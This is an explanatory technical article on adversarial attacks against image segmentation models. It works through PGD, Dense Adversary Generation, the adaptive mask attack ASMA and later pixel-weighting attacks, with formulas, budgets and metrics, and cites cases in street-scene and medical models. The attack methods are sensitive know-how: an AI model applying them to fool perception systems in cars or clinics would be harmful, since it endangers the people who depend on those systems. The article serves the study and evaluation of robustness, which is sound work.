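# Adversarial attacks on image segmentation models that target several classes at once

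## What does it mean to attack several classes in a segmentation model?

A semantic segmentation model is a neural network that gives every pixel of an image one label from a fixed list of classes, such as road, pedestrian or sky. Engineers use these models to interpret street scenes for self-driving cars, and medical researchers use them to outline organs and tumours. Like other image-recognition networks, they are vulnerable to adversarial attacks, in which an attacker makes the model mislabel pixels by adding a small change to the image, called a perturbation, that is often too faint for a person to notice.

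An attacker can fairly easily make a segmentation model mislabel pixels, but choosing which labels it assigns instead is harder. It is an open question how much harder this gets when the attack involves several classes at once. "Several classes" can mean at least four things, and a result about one may not hold for the others.

### From an image to a label map

A colour image of height $H$ and width $W$ is a block of $3 \times H \times W$ numbers. For each position the model computes $M$ raw scores, one per class. These scores are the logits, so the full output is a block of size $M \times H \times W$. The label at output pixel $i$ is the class with the highest logit there:

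$$\hat{y}_i = \arg\max_c f(x)_{c,i}$$

Cityscapes, a standard collection of street scenes, has 19 classes and images of 2048 by 1024 pixels, so a segmentation model produces about 2.1 million labels and nearly 40 million logits per image.

A three-class model might give one output pixel logits of 5.0 for road, 4.6 for pavement and 1.0 for car, and so label it road. The softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, turns these logits into probabilities of about 59%, 40% and 1%. An attacker has to close a gap of 0.4 to change the label to pavement, or 4.0 to change it to car. The label map doesn't change until another score overtakes the one for road.

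The attacker can edit only the colours of input pixels, and each input pixel influences the labels of a neighbourhood of output pixels.

### How the attacker uses gradients

During training, an engineer holds the images fixed and adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss. An attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image. The usual loss is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a chosen label, averaged over all $N$ output pixels:

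$$L(x, y) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_{y_i,i}(x)$$

The gradient of this loss with respect to the image has one entry per colour value, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. If the attacker nudges every colour value in the direction of its entry's sign, the average probability of the correct labels tends to fall.

The simplest attack takes one such step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for taking many small ones, a method known as projected gradient descent (PGD):

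$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\left(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x^{(t)}, y)\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ is the projection, which keeps the total change to the image within the attacker's limit. They restarted PGD from up to 100,000 random points around the same image and found that the final losses clustered tightly. From this they conjectured that no other method relying only on gradients would do much better. Their experiments were on small image classifiers, with one label per image. In segmentation, the loss is averaged over millions of pixels, so the attacker also has to decide which pixels to focus on.

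To steer the labels towards a chosen result, the attacker replaces the correct labels $y$ with a target mask $t$, a complete label map of the desired output, and steps downhill instead of uphill:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\left(x^{(t)} - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x^{(t)}, t)\right)$$

The superscript $t$ counts steps, and the other $t$ is the mask. Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017) used this form in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*. They took 60 steps of size 1 on the 0–255 colour scale and limited the total change in each colour value to 10, so a value of 120 could end up anywhere from 110 to 130.

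All of this assumes a white-box attack, in which the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients through it. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that access. In *The Attack Generator*, Assion, Schlicht and colleagues (2019) subdivided black-box attacks by what the attacker can see: the logits, only the final labels, or no output at all.

### Perturbation budgets

The perturbation budget is the largest change the attacker allows. Under the L-infinity norm, no colour value may change by more than $\varepsilon$, which researchers usually write as a fraction of the colour range, such as 4/255 or 8/255. Under the L2 norm, the limit applies to the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can change a few values a lot and leave the rest alone.

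The norm also changes the PGD step. For L-infinity, the attacker uses the sign of the gradient. The attacker divides the gradient by its length for L2, as described in *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks* (2019). The L2 projection in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) rescales the whole perturbation to a radius $R$, then clamps the colours to their valid range.

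L2 limits are hard to compare across papers without knowing the image size and colour scale, because the L2 length of the same visible change grows with both. Changing every value of a 512 by 512 colour image by 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 28 on a 0–1 colour scale, and doubling the height and width raises this to about 56. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a robustness benchmark, pairs an L-infinity limit of 8/255 with an L2 limit of 64, and *Indirect Local Attacks* sets its L2 limit at 100.

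Ordinary models lose most of their accuracy at tiny budgets. In *TsallisPGD*, Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026) ran PGD with plain cross-entropy on PSPNet, a 2017 segmentation network that labels 95.3% of Cityscapes pixels correctly on clean images. Its accuracy fell to 22.1% at 0.25/255 and to 5.3% at 0.5/255. Both budgets are smaller than one step of an ordinary 8-bit image file, so these results apply to values fed directly into the network, not to saved images. Adversarially trained models, which have learned from attacked images, withstand much larger budgets. The accuracy of one such model fell from 92.7% to 89.0% at 4/255 and to 53.1% at 12/255.

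Some attacks do as much damage as possible within a limit on perturbation size, while others fix the damage and look for the smallest perturbation that causes it. Results for the first kind are reported as a success rate and for the second as a perturbation size. These measure different things, so we learn very little by comparing them.

### When has an attack succeeded?

For a single output pixel the conditions are short. An untargeted attack succeeds when the model gives the pixel any label other than the correct one:

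$$\arg\max_c f(x+\delta)_{c,i} \neq y_i$$

A targeted attack succeeds only when the pixel takes the label the attacker chose:

$$\arg\max_c f(x+\delta)_{c,i} = t_i$$

In a model with 21 classes, an untargeted attack can change a pixel to any of 20 wrong labels, while a targeted attack must produce one chosen label. With two classes, these goals are the same because there is only one wrong label. *Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017) makes this point about classifiers. It also applies to individual pixels in segmentation, but not to whole masks. A two-class target mask usually matches the model's current output at many pixels, where a targeted attack must keep the label and an untargeted attack would flip it.

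An attack on a whole image has one condition to meet per pixel. Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed (2022), in *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation*, counted more than two million conditions for a Cityscapes image and called an attack successful once it met 99% of them. They admitted that this threshold is arbitrary, but some threshold is unavoidable because an attack can ruin a segmentation map even if a few pixels don't meet their conditions.

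### Four meanings of "several classes"

In one kind of multi-class attack, the target mask has several labels, so the attacker tries to make the model assign different classes to different regions. *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation* (2018) includes a target filled with one class and, at the other extreme, a target cut into 19 equal strips, each with its own class. Both attacks target every pixel of the image, but only the strips require a single perturbation to push different parts of the image towards different classes.

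Attacking several classes can mean changing several victim classes at once. A victim class is one whose pixels the attacker wants the model to label differently, and a target class is one the attacker wants them labelled as. An attack can have many of either or both. An attacker who turns a street scene's pedestrians into whatever surrounds them has one victim class but may need road, pavement and building as targets. Rony and colleagues used background as the only target on Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs with 20 object classes plus background, so any of the object classes could be a victim. The Dense Adversary Generation attack of *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (2017) has many victims and many targets because it pairs each class with a randomly drawn wrong one.

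An untargeted attack can try to erase every class present in the model's prediction, regardless of which labels replace them. *SegPAR* (Song, Go and colleagues, 2026) presents a black-box attack of this kind. It records which pixels the model first assigned to each class, searches for harmful edits within each of those regions separately, and counts the pixels whose labels have changed from the first prediction. On Cityscapes, it reduced the mean overlap score of a PSPNet model from 0.793 to 0.057 while editing about 3.5% of the input pixels. Across 19 classes, that mean corresponds to a total of about 1.1, so hardly any class can have kept a high score. This is strong evidence that an attack can destroy many classes at once, but it doesn't show whether an attacker can choose the labels that replace them.

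An attack may be called multiclass because the model has many classes, even if the attack targets only a few of them. *Multiclass ASMA vs Targeted PGD Attack in Image Segmentation* (Vo, Xie and Patel, 2022) applies the Adaptive Segmentation Mask Attack (ASMA), a targeted method first tried on two-class medical models, to models with 21 classes. "Multiclass" in the title refers to those 21. A target mask showing an aeroplane against background contains two of them. The other 19 still matter because the model can assign any of them to a pixel that the attack has pushed off its original label, but the attack doesn't aim to produce them.

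Three counts therefore describe an attack better than the word "multiclass" does.

| Attack | Source | Classes in the model | Victim classes | Target classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background everywhere, Pascal VOC | Rony and colleagues | 21 | every object class present | 1 |
| Pedestrians hidden, Cityscapes | Metzen and colleagues | 19 | 1 | whichever classes lie nearby |
| Nineteen strips, Cityscapes | *Characterizing Adversarial Examples* | 19 | every class present | 19 |
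| Damage to all classes, Cityscapes | Song and colleagues | 19 | every class present | none chosen |

These counts are easy to mix up because papers use "target" in different senses. "An attack on three targeted classes" can mean that three classes vanish or that three appear. Metzen and colleagues call pedestrians the "target class" when the attacker removes them, and *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) uses the term the same way. Chen, Wang and Crandall (2021), in *Semantically Stealthy Adversarial Attacks against Segmentation Models*, likewise write of manipulating "targeted labels" while preserving "non-targeted" ones. In the survey by Yuan and colleagues, the target is the class the attacker wants in the output, which is the sense used here. In the Dense Adversary Generation paper, "targets" are the pixels or objects that the model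 has to recognise.

### Measuring the result

Every common measure compares the attacked output with a reference mask, so a score means little unless readers know which reference it uses. The reference can be the ground truth drawn by human annotators, the model's output on the clean image, or the attacker's target mask.

Pixel accuracy is the share of output pixels whose label matches the reference. Intersection over union (IoU) looks at one class at a time:

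$$\mathrm{IoU}_c = \frac{\text{pixels labelled } c \text{ in both masks}}{\text{pixels labelled } c \text{ in at least one mask}}$$

Mean IoU (mIoU) is the average of the IoU over classes. The IoU of a class absent from both masks is zero divided by zero, so whoever computes the average has to leave that class out or assign it a value.

Suppose an image has 100 pixels, and the target mask has 80 background pixels and 20 object pixels. If the attacked model labels every pixel background, pixel accuracy against the target is 80%, which seems high. But the object's IoU is 0/20 and the background's is 80/100, so mIoU is only 40%. Pixel accuracy would also be 80% if the model had already labelled every pixel background before the attack and the attack had changed nothing.

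A different attack might leave 10 of the 20 object pixels correctly labeled and make the model label 10 background pixels as the object. Accuracy is 80% after either attack, but the object's IoU after this one is 10 out of 30, or 33%.

Mean IoU has the opposite weakness. If the 20 object pixels are 15 of person and 5 of dog, and the model matches the target everywhere except that it labels the dog as background, accuracy is 95% but mIoU is about 65%, because the dog's five pixels count for a third of the average. Rony and colleagues objected to mIoU for this bias towards small regions and preferred to count pixels. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (2024), Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity argued nearly the reverse, because background makes up 74% of the pixels in Pascal VOC's validation images and pixel counts can therefore hide the loss of every small object.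 They also distinguished pooling all images before computing each class's IoU from scoring each image and then averaging. For one adversarially trained model under their attacks at 8/255, pixel accuracy was 71.8%, pooled mIoU 32.8% and image-by-image mIoU 13.2%. Matyasko and colleagues' newer attack, on a model of the same design and at the same budget, still left a wide gap between the two measures, with 72.8% accuracy and an mIoU of 39.0%. For attacks that steer several classes, it is safer to report IoU for each target class alongside pixel accuracy.

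"Attack success rate" has no settled definition. Some papers compute it over all pixels. The untargeted rate is then 100% minus the pixel accuracy against the correct labels, and the targeted rate is the pixel accuracy against the target mask. Both rates give little weight to small objects. Other papers count only the victim pixels, or the share of images that pass a threshold such as Rony's 99%.

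Whether a high IoU means that an attack succeeded or failed can depend on which mask the prediction is compared with. *Impact of Adversarial Examples on Deep Learning Models for Biomedical Image Segmentation* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve, 2019), which introduced ASMA, measured IoU against the target mask, ignoring pixels that are background in both masks, so a high score means the attack succeeded. Vo and colleagues describe their IoU as a comparison with the original mask, under which a high score means the attack failed. Metzen and colleagues reported both comparisons for a perturbation built on one network and tested on PSPNet. The attack destroyed most of the correct segmentation, reducing IoU with the ground truth from 75.8% to 8.8%, but it largely failed to produce the target segmentation, since IoU with the target mask was only 9.5%.

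## How does the adaptive mask attack choose its pixels?

ASMA takes its gradient only from active pixels, the output pixels that don't yet match the attacker's goal. This lets it ignore pixels it has already changed as intended and work on the rest. The idea is at least two years older than ASMA. Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), presented in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* in 2017, also drops pixels as it goes, but has a looser test for when a pixel is finished.

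### Dense Adversary Generation

DAG first assigns every output pixel a wrong label as its target. For each image, the attacker shuffles the list of classes so that each class is replaced by a different one. If the shuffle replaces dog with train, train becomes the target label at every dog pixel. The map of target labels therefore has the same outlines as the correct map, but with different classes inside them.

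The loss compares two logits at each pixel:

$$L = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[f_{l_n}(X,n) - f_{l'_n}(X,n)\right]$$

Here $f_c(X,n)$ is the logit of class $c$ at output pixel $n$, $l_n$ is the correct label and $l'_n$ is the wanted label. The road pixel from the earlier example has logits of 5.0 for road, 4.6 for pavement and 1.0 for car. If the wanted label is car, this pixel adds 4.0 to the loss. The attack reduces the loss by lowering the road logit and raising the car logit.

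At step $m$ the model labels the current image $X_m$ again, and the attack collects the pixels that still have their correct label. This is the active target set, $\mathcal{T}_m$, and only its members contribute to the next change:

$$r_m = \sum_{n \in \mathcal{T}_m}\left[\nabla f_{l'_n}(X_m,n) - \nabla f_{l_n}(X_m,n)\right]$$

The attack rescales $r_m$ so that its largest entry is 0.5 on the 0–255 colour scale, adds it to the image and repeats. The rescaling keeps the largest change per step the same however many pixels are active. The attack stops when the active set is empty or after 200 steps.

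A pixel leaves the active set as soon as the model gives it any wrong label, even if it isn't the wanted one. Suppose a few steps lower the road logit in the example to 4.5 and raise the car logit to 1.6. Pavement, still at 4.6, now has the highest logit, so the model labels the pixel pavement and the attack drops it from the active set, although the car logit is still far lower. DAG therefore combines a targeted loss with an untargeted test for when a pixel is finished. The paper's opening illustration seems to show this happening. A region that the model first labelled dog ends up partly train and partly person, although the shuffle gives all dog pixels the same wanted label.

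DAG worked very well as an untargeted attack on the models of its day. On 736 images from Pascal VOC, it reduced the mIoU of FCN-VGG, an early segmentation network, from 65.5% to 4.1% in an average of 54 steps. The mIoU of a smaller network, FCN-Alex, fell from 48.0% to 4.0% in an average of 32 steps. Fewer than 1% of images still had active pixels when the attack reached its step limit. The attack excluded pixels whose true class was background, which probably accounts for most of the remaining 4%. A mean of 4% over 21 classes adds up to roughly 85%, about what a single, nearly intact class would contribute.

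The perturbations carried over to other networks only when the architecture was similar. Those computed on FCN-VGG reduced the mIoU of DeepLab, a newer segmentation network, from 70.7% to 45.2% when DeepLab was built on the same VGG image classifier. With a different classifier, ResNet-101, DeepLab's mIoU fell only from 76.1% to 74.0%.

None of those networks had any defence. In 2024 Halmosi and colleagues ran DAG on a range of Cityscapes models, including adversarially trained ones, with the perturbation reduced to 8/255. With the better of two step sizes, DAG lowered the image-by-image mIoU of an ordinary DeepLabv3 model from 51.2% to 1.0%. It had no effect on two models trained only on attacked images, which scored 33.4% and 32.7% on clean images and 0.1 points higher under DAG. The best single attack on each model reduced their scores to 17.2% and 23.1%, so DAG is a poor test of defended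 models.

It's less clear how well DAG can produce a result of the attacker's choosing. The 2017 paper includes two images in which the attack makes the model output regions of aeroplane and bus against background, but it gives no success rate for such targets. Ozbulak and colleagues objected that DAG's usual output looks unrealistic, especially in medicine, because the attacker hasn't specified its shape and a strange outline reveals the tampering. They designed ASMA to produce a convincing shape and called it the first attack on segmentation to do so, but Metzen and colleagues had used complete target masks two years earlier to hide pedestrians in street scenes.

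### From a static mask to an adaptive one

In ASMA the attacker supplies a complete target mask $Y^A$. The stated aim is to find the perturbation $P$ with the smallest L2 length for which the model's output equals that mask:

$$\min_P \|P\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \arg\max_c\, g(X+P)_c = Y^A$$

The colours of $X+P$ must also stay in their valid range, here 0 to 1. The attack works towards this goal in small steps:

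$$X_{n+1} = X_n + \alpha P_n$$

As in PGD, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $P_n$ is the direction of the change. Ozbulak and colleagues developed the full attack in three stages and measured each one.

The simplest version uses a static mask:

$$P_n = \sum_{c=0}^{M-1} \nabla_x\left(g(X_n)_c \odot \mathbb{1}_{\{Y^A = c\}}\right)$$

The term $g(X_n)_c$ is the model's map of scores for class $c$. The indicator $\mathbb{1}_{\{Y^A=c\}}$ is a map with ones where the attacker wants class $c$ and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying the two maps entry by entry, written $\odot$, keeps the class-$c$ scores at those pixels and sets the rest to zero. Across all classes, this leaves one score per output pixel, the score of the label the attacker wants there, and the attack increases the total of these scores.

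Unlike DAG's formula, this one has no term that pushes the original label down. The attack doesn't need one against a two-class model that outputs probabilities, because raising the probability of background lowers that of the object by the same amount. But logits don't have a fixed sum, so the original label's logit can rise along with the target label's, and the pixel's predicted label may never change. The paper calls $g$ the network's "prediction", which could mean probabilities or logits.

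The static mask is also inefficient because every output pixel contributes to the gradient at every step, including those that already have their target label. For example, a background pixel that should stay background still pushes the image towards a background prediction, which can interfere with changing the pixels that don't yet have their target label.

The adaptive mask adds one more factor:

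$$P_n = \sum_{c=0}^{M-1} \nabla_x\left(g(X_n)_c \odot \mathbb{1}_{\{Y^A = c\}} \odot \mathbb{1}_{\{\arg\max g(X_n) \neq c\}}\right)$$

The new indicator is 1 where the model's current label differs from $c$ and 0 elsewhere. A pixel therefore contributes only if the attacker wants class $c$ there and the model predicts another class. The attack recomputes this mask at every step but holds it constant when computing the gradient, because the arg max jumps between labels and has no useful derivative.

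In ASMA, a pixel is finished only when it has the target label, whereas in DAG any wrong label is enough. With two classes, this makes no difference at a pixel that has to change, because there is only one wrong label. With three or more, such a pixel can have a wrong label that isn't the target, which makes it finished in DAG but not in ASMA.

The adaptive mask creates a new problem with the step size. ASMA doesn't rescale its gradient as DAG does, so the total push tends to shrink as pixels drop out. If $\alpha$ is small, the attack stalls before it reaches the last pixels, and if $\alpha$ is large, the early steps change the image far more than necessary. In the third stage, Ozbulak and colleagues therefore made the step grow as the prediction approaches the target:

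$$\alpha_n = \beta \times \mathrm{IoU}(Y^A, Y_n) + \tau$$

Here $Y_n$ is the model's current label map, and $\beta$ and $\tau$ are constants that the attacker sets. The constant $\tau$ keeps the step above zero when there is no overlap yet. With $\beta = 5\times10^{-6}$ and $\tau = 10^{-7}$, the step grows from $10^{-7}$ at no overlap to $5.1\times10^{-6}$ at full overlap.

### An example with four pixels

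Suppose an image has four output pixels and the model has three classes, where 0 is background. The attacker wants the labels (1, 1, 2, 0), and the model initially outputs (0, 1, 0, 0). After some steps, the model outputs (1, 1, 0, 0).

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Active pixels | IoU | Step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target mask | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | | | |
| Starting prediction | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 and 3 | 1/3 | about $1.8\times10^{-6}$ |
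| Later prediction | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2/3 | about $3.4\times10^{-6}$ |

The adaptive mask first takes its gradient from pixel 1's score for class 1 and pixel 3's score for class 2. Once pixel 1 has the label the attacker wants, it uses only pixel 3's score. A static mask would use all four pixels throughout.

Pixel 4 doesn't count towards the IoU because it is background in both masks. Of the other three pixels, one matches at the start and two match later. The step size is therefore $5\times10^{-6}\times\frac{1}{3}+10^{-7}$ at the start and $5\times10^{-6}\times\frac{2}{3}+10^{-7}$ later.

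Suppose the attack pushes pixel 3 from class 0 to class 1. The output is (1, 1, 1, 0), which is still wrong, and pixel 3 remains active in ASMA. In DAG, with class 0 as the original label, pixel 3 would drop out.

In this example, the larger step almost exactly makes up for the lost pixel. If every active pixel contributes an equal push in the same direction, two pixels at the smaller step give a total push of $3.5\times10^{-6}$, and one pixel at the larger step gives $3.4\times10^{-6}$. This doesn't hold in general, so the formula delays the slowdown but doesn't prevent it. With 100 pixels that are not background in both masks, an IoU of 50% leaves 50 active pixels and a total push of $1.3\times10^{-4}$. At 99%, one active pixel remains, the step has nearly reached its maximum, and the push is about 26 times smaller.

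### Active pixels are not the pixels that change

The mask in ASMA applies to the output. It determines which pixels' scores the attack tries to raise, but does not directly determine which input pixels change colour. When pixel 3 is the only active pixel, the attack calculates how each colour value in the image affects pixel 3's score for class 2. Because that score depends on a whole neighbourhood of the image, the effect can also be nonzero at the positions of pixels 1, 2 and 4. The attack may therefore alter the colours at all four positions to correct one label.

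The attack doesn't pick these locations explicitly, but their pattern matters a great deal. In the DAG experiments, the researchers randomly shuffled the rows and columns of finished perturbations, which keeps the size of the change but destroys its layout. FCN-VGG then scored 65.47%, almost the same as its 65.49% on clean images, compared with 4.09% under the intact perturbation.

Since changes spread across the image, a step that fixes one pixel's prediction can undo another's. In the example, the update for pixel 3 might return pixel 1 to background and leave the output at (0, 1, 2, 0). ASMA compares the whole prediction with the target mask at every step, so pixel 1 would become active again at the next one. If the attack permanently dropped pixels once they matched the target, it would miss this error.

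Song and colleagues met the same problem in 2026 in their black-box attack, which adds harmful edits over many rounds. They use the term "reversion failure" for cases where new noise returns an already fooled pixel to its original class. An older scoring rule counted every pixel whose label changed from one round to the next, so a pixel that reverted to its correct label raised the score as much as a newly fooled one. Their replacement compares each round with the model's first prediction, so a reverted pixel lowers the score. In ASMA, which is a targeted attack, the fixed target mask plays the same role as that first prediction.

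Rechecking repairs such damage only after it has happened. A pixel that has just taken its target label may favor that label only slightly, and the ASMA gradient then does nothing to keep it there. The pixel can flip back, become active again, get fixed and flip again. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023) cites this risk as the reason *SegPGD* (2022), which came after ASMA, gradually restores some weight to pixels it has already fooled.

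### Results on two-class models

In 2019, Ozbulak and colleagues tested ASMA on two U-Nets, a type of network common in medical segmentation. One outlined the optic disc in eye images from a glaucoma dataset, and the other outlined skin lesions. Each network had two classes, object and background. They report averages over 1,000 attacks for each dataset. They drew each target mask at random from the masks of other images in the same dataset, so that the attacked output would have a medically plausible shape.

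| Version of the attack | Glaucoma: IoU with target | Glaucoma: L2 change | Skin lesions: IoU with target | Skin lesions: L2 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static mask | 47% | 4.60 | 43% | 11.76 |
| Adaptive mask, fixed step | 94% | 2.82 | 89% | 4.11 |
| Adaptive mask, growing step (ASMA) | 97% | 2.47 | 89% | 3.88 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the adaptive mask. It added 47 of the 50 percentage points gained on glaucoma images and all 46 gained on skin lesions. It also accounts for 84% of the fall in L2 change on glaucoma images and 97% on skin lesions. The attack became both more accurate and less visible, which suggests that much of the static version's perturbation did not help the attack.

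Pixel accuracy helps explain why. By the end of the static attacks on glaucoma images, an average of 94% of output pixels matched the target, although the IoU was only 47%. Most of the matching pixels were background in both masks. Only 6% of the pixels used to compute the static gradient still needed to change, and the other 94% added only unnecessary terms to it.

The growing step had a much smaller effect. On glaucoma images, it raised the average IoU by 3 points and cut the standard deviation between attacks from 7 points to 2. It may mainly have helped attacks that would otherwise have stalled. On skin lesions, it didn't change the average IoU and slightly widened the spread.

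Even the three-point gap is uncertain because of how the researchers chose the settings. They tried four fixed step sizes from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-5}$, each ten times the last, and three values of $\beta$ for the growing step: $10^{-6}$, $5\times10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$. They didn't try a fixed step of $5\times10^{-6}$, although the growing step can reach that size. A finer search of fixed steps might have closed part of the gap. They also picked each version's best setting by its average IoU on the same 1,000 attacks that they report, but with so few settings to choose from, this can't have inflated the scores by much. The jump from 47% to 94% is far too large for either problem to explain.

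However, the experiment compared ASMA only with the static mask, which is a weak baseline, and not with DAG or PGD with cross-entropy. Cross-entropy already reduces a pixel's contribution as the wanted label becomes more probable, so PGD with this loss includes a milder form of the adaptive mask. The results are good evidence that dropping pixels that already have the wanted label improves this attack, but they don't show that ASMA beats other targeted attacks.

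The perturbations were larger than the L2 figures may suggest. The largest change to a single value averaged 0.17 on the 0–1 scale for glaucoma images and 0.16 for skin lesions. Both are more than 40/255, about five times the 8/255 limit used in many robustness tests. Ozbulak and colleagues still describe the perturbations as mostly invisible to the naked eye, and the example images support this.

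According to the paper, ASMA also works with more than two classes. The formulas do extend to any number, but both test models had only two. Vo and colleagues tried the attack on 21-class models in 2022.

### The fixed penalty

Rony and colleagues raised a different objection in 2022. They describe ASMA as an ordinary penalty method, which replaces a hard condition with a penalty for breaking it, and say it leads to large perturbations because the penalty's weight is always 1.

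The weight sets how much extra perturbation the attack will accept in return for a better match with the target. Suppose ten pixels all take their wanted labels once the strength of the change, $d$, reaches 2, and each pixel's score rises by one for every unit of $d$. With $d^2$ as the cost of the change and a weight of $w$ on the scores, the attack minimises

$$d^2 - 10wd$$

which is lowest at $d = 5w$. A weight of 0.4 gives exactly the 2 that is needed. A weight of 1 gives 5, two and a half times too much. If there were two pixels instead of ten, the minimum would be at $d = w$, and a weight of 1 would fall short. No single weight suits every image, and in segmentation the number of pixels pulling on the perturbation can run into the hundreds of thousands.

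The adaptive mask reduces this problem. In the ten-pixel example, all the pixels drop out once $d$ reaches 2, so the attack doesn't keep increasing it to 5. That fits the large fall in L2 change when Ozbulak and colleagues switched from the static mask. But real pixels don't all drop out at the same time. Early steps may make changes for one group of pixels that later steps make unnecessary, and ASMA's published formulas for $P_n$ have no term that would shrink the perturbation again, even though the stated aim is to minimise its length.

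Rony and colleagues' attack gives each pixel a separate penalty weight and adjusts the weights as it runs. Their benchmark compares it with DAG, which they call greedy because it keeps adding gradients from unfinished pixels without trying to keep the total small. To make 99% of pixels wrong on Cityscapes with the DeepLabV3+ model, DAG needed a median L-infinity change of 6.3/255 and their attack needed 0.24/255. When both had to produce a set target mask, the figures were 11.3/255 and 1.15/255. ASMA also accumulates gradients from active pixels, so its perturbations are probably larger than necessary too. The benchmark doesn't include ASMA, so the size of that excess is unknown, and it would be measured in a different norm.

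The comparison would be easy to run because *Adversarial Library*, Rony's collection of attack code, still included both DAG and ASMA in its June 2026 release. The library lists ASMA among the attacks that minimize the L2 change.

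## How do later attacks divide their effort among pixels?

ASMA gives active pixels full weight and finished pixels none. Most later attacks divide the weight less sharply, and they are untargeted, with the goal of fooling as many pixels as possible. PGD with plain cross-entropy is poorly suited to that goal because it gives the most weight to pixels it has already fooled.

### Why plain cross-entropy wastes effort

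Each output pixel influences the attack through its logits. If $y$ is the correct label and $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$, the gradient of the pixel's cross-entropy with respect to the logit $u_k$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_k} = p_k - \mathbb{1}_{\{k=y\}}$$

An untargeted attack moves uphill, so it pushes the correct class's logit down with strength $1-p_y$ and each wrong class's logit up with strength $p_k$. Croce, Singh and Hein proved bounds on the length of this gradient in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*. With $K$ classes,

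$$\frac{K}{K-1}(1-p_y)^2 \;\le\; \|\nabla_u L\|_2^2 \;\le\; (1-p_y)^2 + (1-p_y)$$

The lower bound is exact when the wrong classes share the remaining probability evenly. The upper bound can be tightened to $2(1-p_y)^2$, because the squares of the probabilities never add up to more than the square of their sum. The length of a pixel's gradient is therefore between $1-p_y$ and $1.42(1-p_y)$, and it grows as the correct class loses probability.

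In a three-class model, a pixel that is still classified correctly, with 98% probability on the right class and 1% on each of the others, has a gradient of length 0.024. A pixel that the attack has already fooled, with 1% on the right class and 98% on one wrong class, has a gradient of length 1.39. The fooled pixel therefore influences the attack 57 times as strongly, although changing it further gains the attacker nothing.

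An L-infinity attack uses only the sign of the summed gradient, so doubling every pixel's contribution makes no difference. Only each pixel's share of the total matters. The bounds don't fully determine that share, because a pixel's effect on the image also depends on how strongly its logits respond to the colours. But Gu, Zhao and colleagues observed the problem directly in *SegPGD*. They split the loss during an attack into the part from correct pixels and the part from fooled ones, and most of it came from the fooled pixels.

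### Taking weight off fooled pixels

The usual remedy is to multiply each pixel's cross-entropy by a weight $w_i$:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \log p_{y_i,i}$$

Croce and colleagues proposed masked cross-entropy, which gives a pixel's loss a weight of 1 while the model labels the pixel correctly and 0 otherwise. DAG uses the same test to decide whether a pixel is finished, but with a different loss.

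SegPGD gives correct pixels a weight of $1-\lambda$ and fooled pixels a weight of $\lambda$, where $\lambda$ rises over the $T$ steps of the attack:

$$\lambda(t) = \frac{t-1}{2T}$$

In an attack of 100 steps, fooled pixels have no weight at step 1. At step 51, a correct pixel has three times the weight of a fooled one, and by step 100 the two weights are almost equal. Gu and colleagues found that keeping $\lambda$ at zero worked poorly because the ignored pixels became correct again, as described earlier.

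Croce and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Their masked loss, which keeps $\lambda$ at zero throughout, reduced pixel accuracy the most of five single attacks in 11 of 18 tests. The step size probably explains much of the disagreement. SegPGD used a fixed step of 0.01 on the 0–1 colour scale, about a third of its 8/255 budget, so a single step could undo a lot of earlier progress. Croce and colleagues used APGD, a version of PGD that shrinks its steps when progress stalls. They also applied the mask only when computing the gradient and measured progress by the unmasked loss, because the masked loss can fall as more pixels drop out of it.

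Some misclassified pixels may have been wrong before the attack began. In *RP-PGD* (2025), Zhang, Shi and colleagues separated these from the pixels that the attack had caused to be misclassified. In an attack of $N$ steps, the weights at step $i$ are $(2N-i)/2N$ for pixels that have been correct throughout, $(i-1)/2N$ for pixels that the attack has made wrong at least once, and a constant $1/2N$ for pixels that were wrong from the start. They justify the last weight with an experiment in which fewer than 1% of the initially wrong pixels became correct during 100 steps of PGD. But that experiment used plain cross-entropy, which pushes wrong pixels hardest, so it doesn't show that they would stay wrong with almost no weight.

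### Smooth weights

A rule based on the predicted label changes a pixel's weight abruptly when the label flips. Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, replaced it with a weight that changes gradually:

$$w_i = \cos(p_i, e_{y_i}) = \frac{p_{y_i,i}}{\|p_i\|_2}$$

Here $p_i$ is the pixel's list of class probabilities, and $e_{y_i}$ is a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. The road pixel from the earlier example has probabilities of 59% for road, 40% for pavement and 1% for car, so its weight is 0.83. If road falls to 5% and pavement rises to 95%, the weight falls to 0.05.

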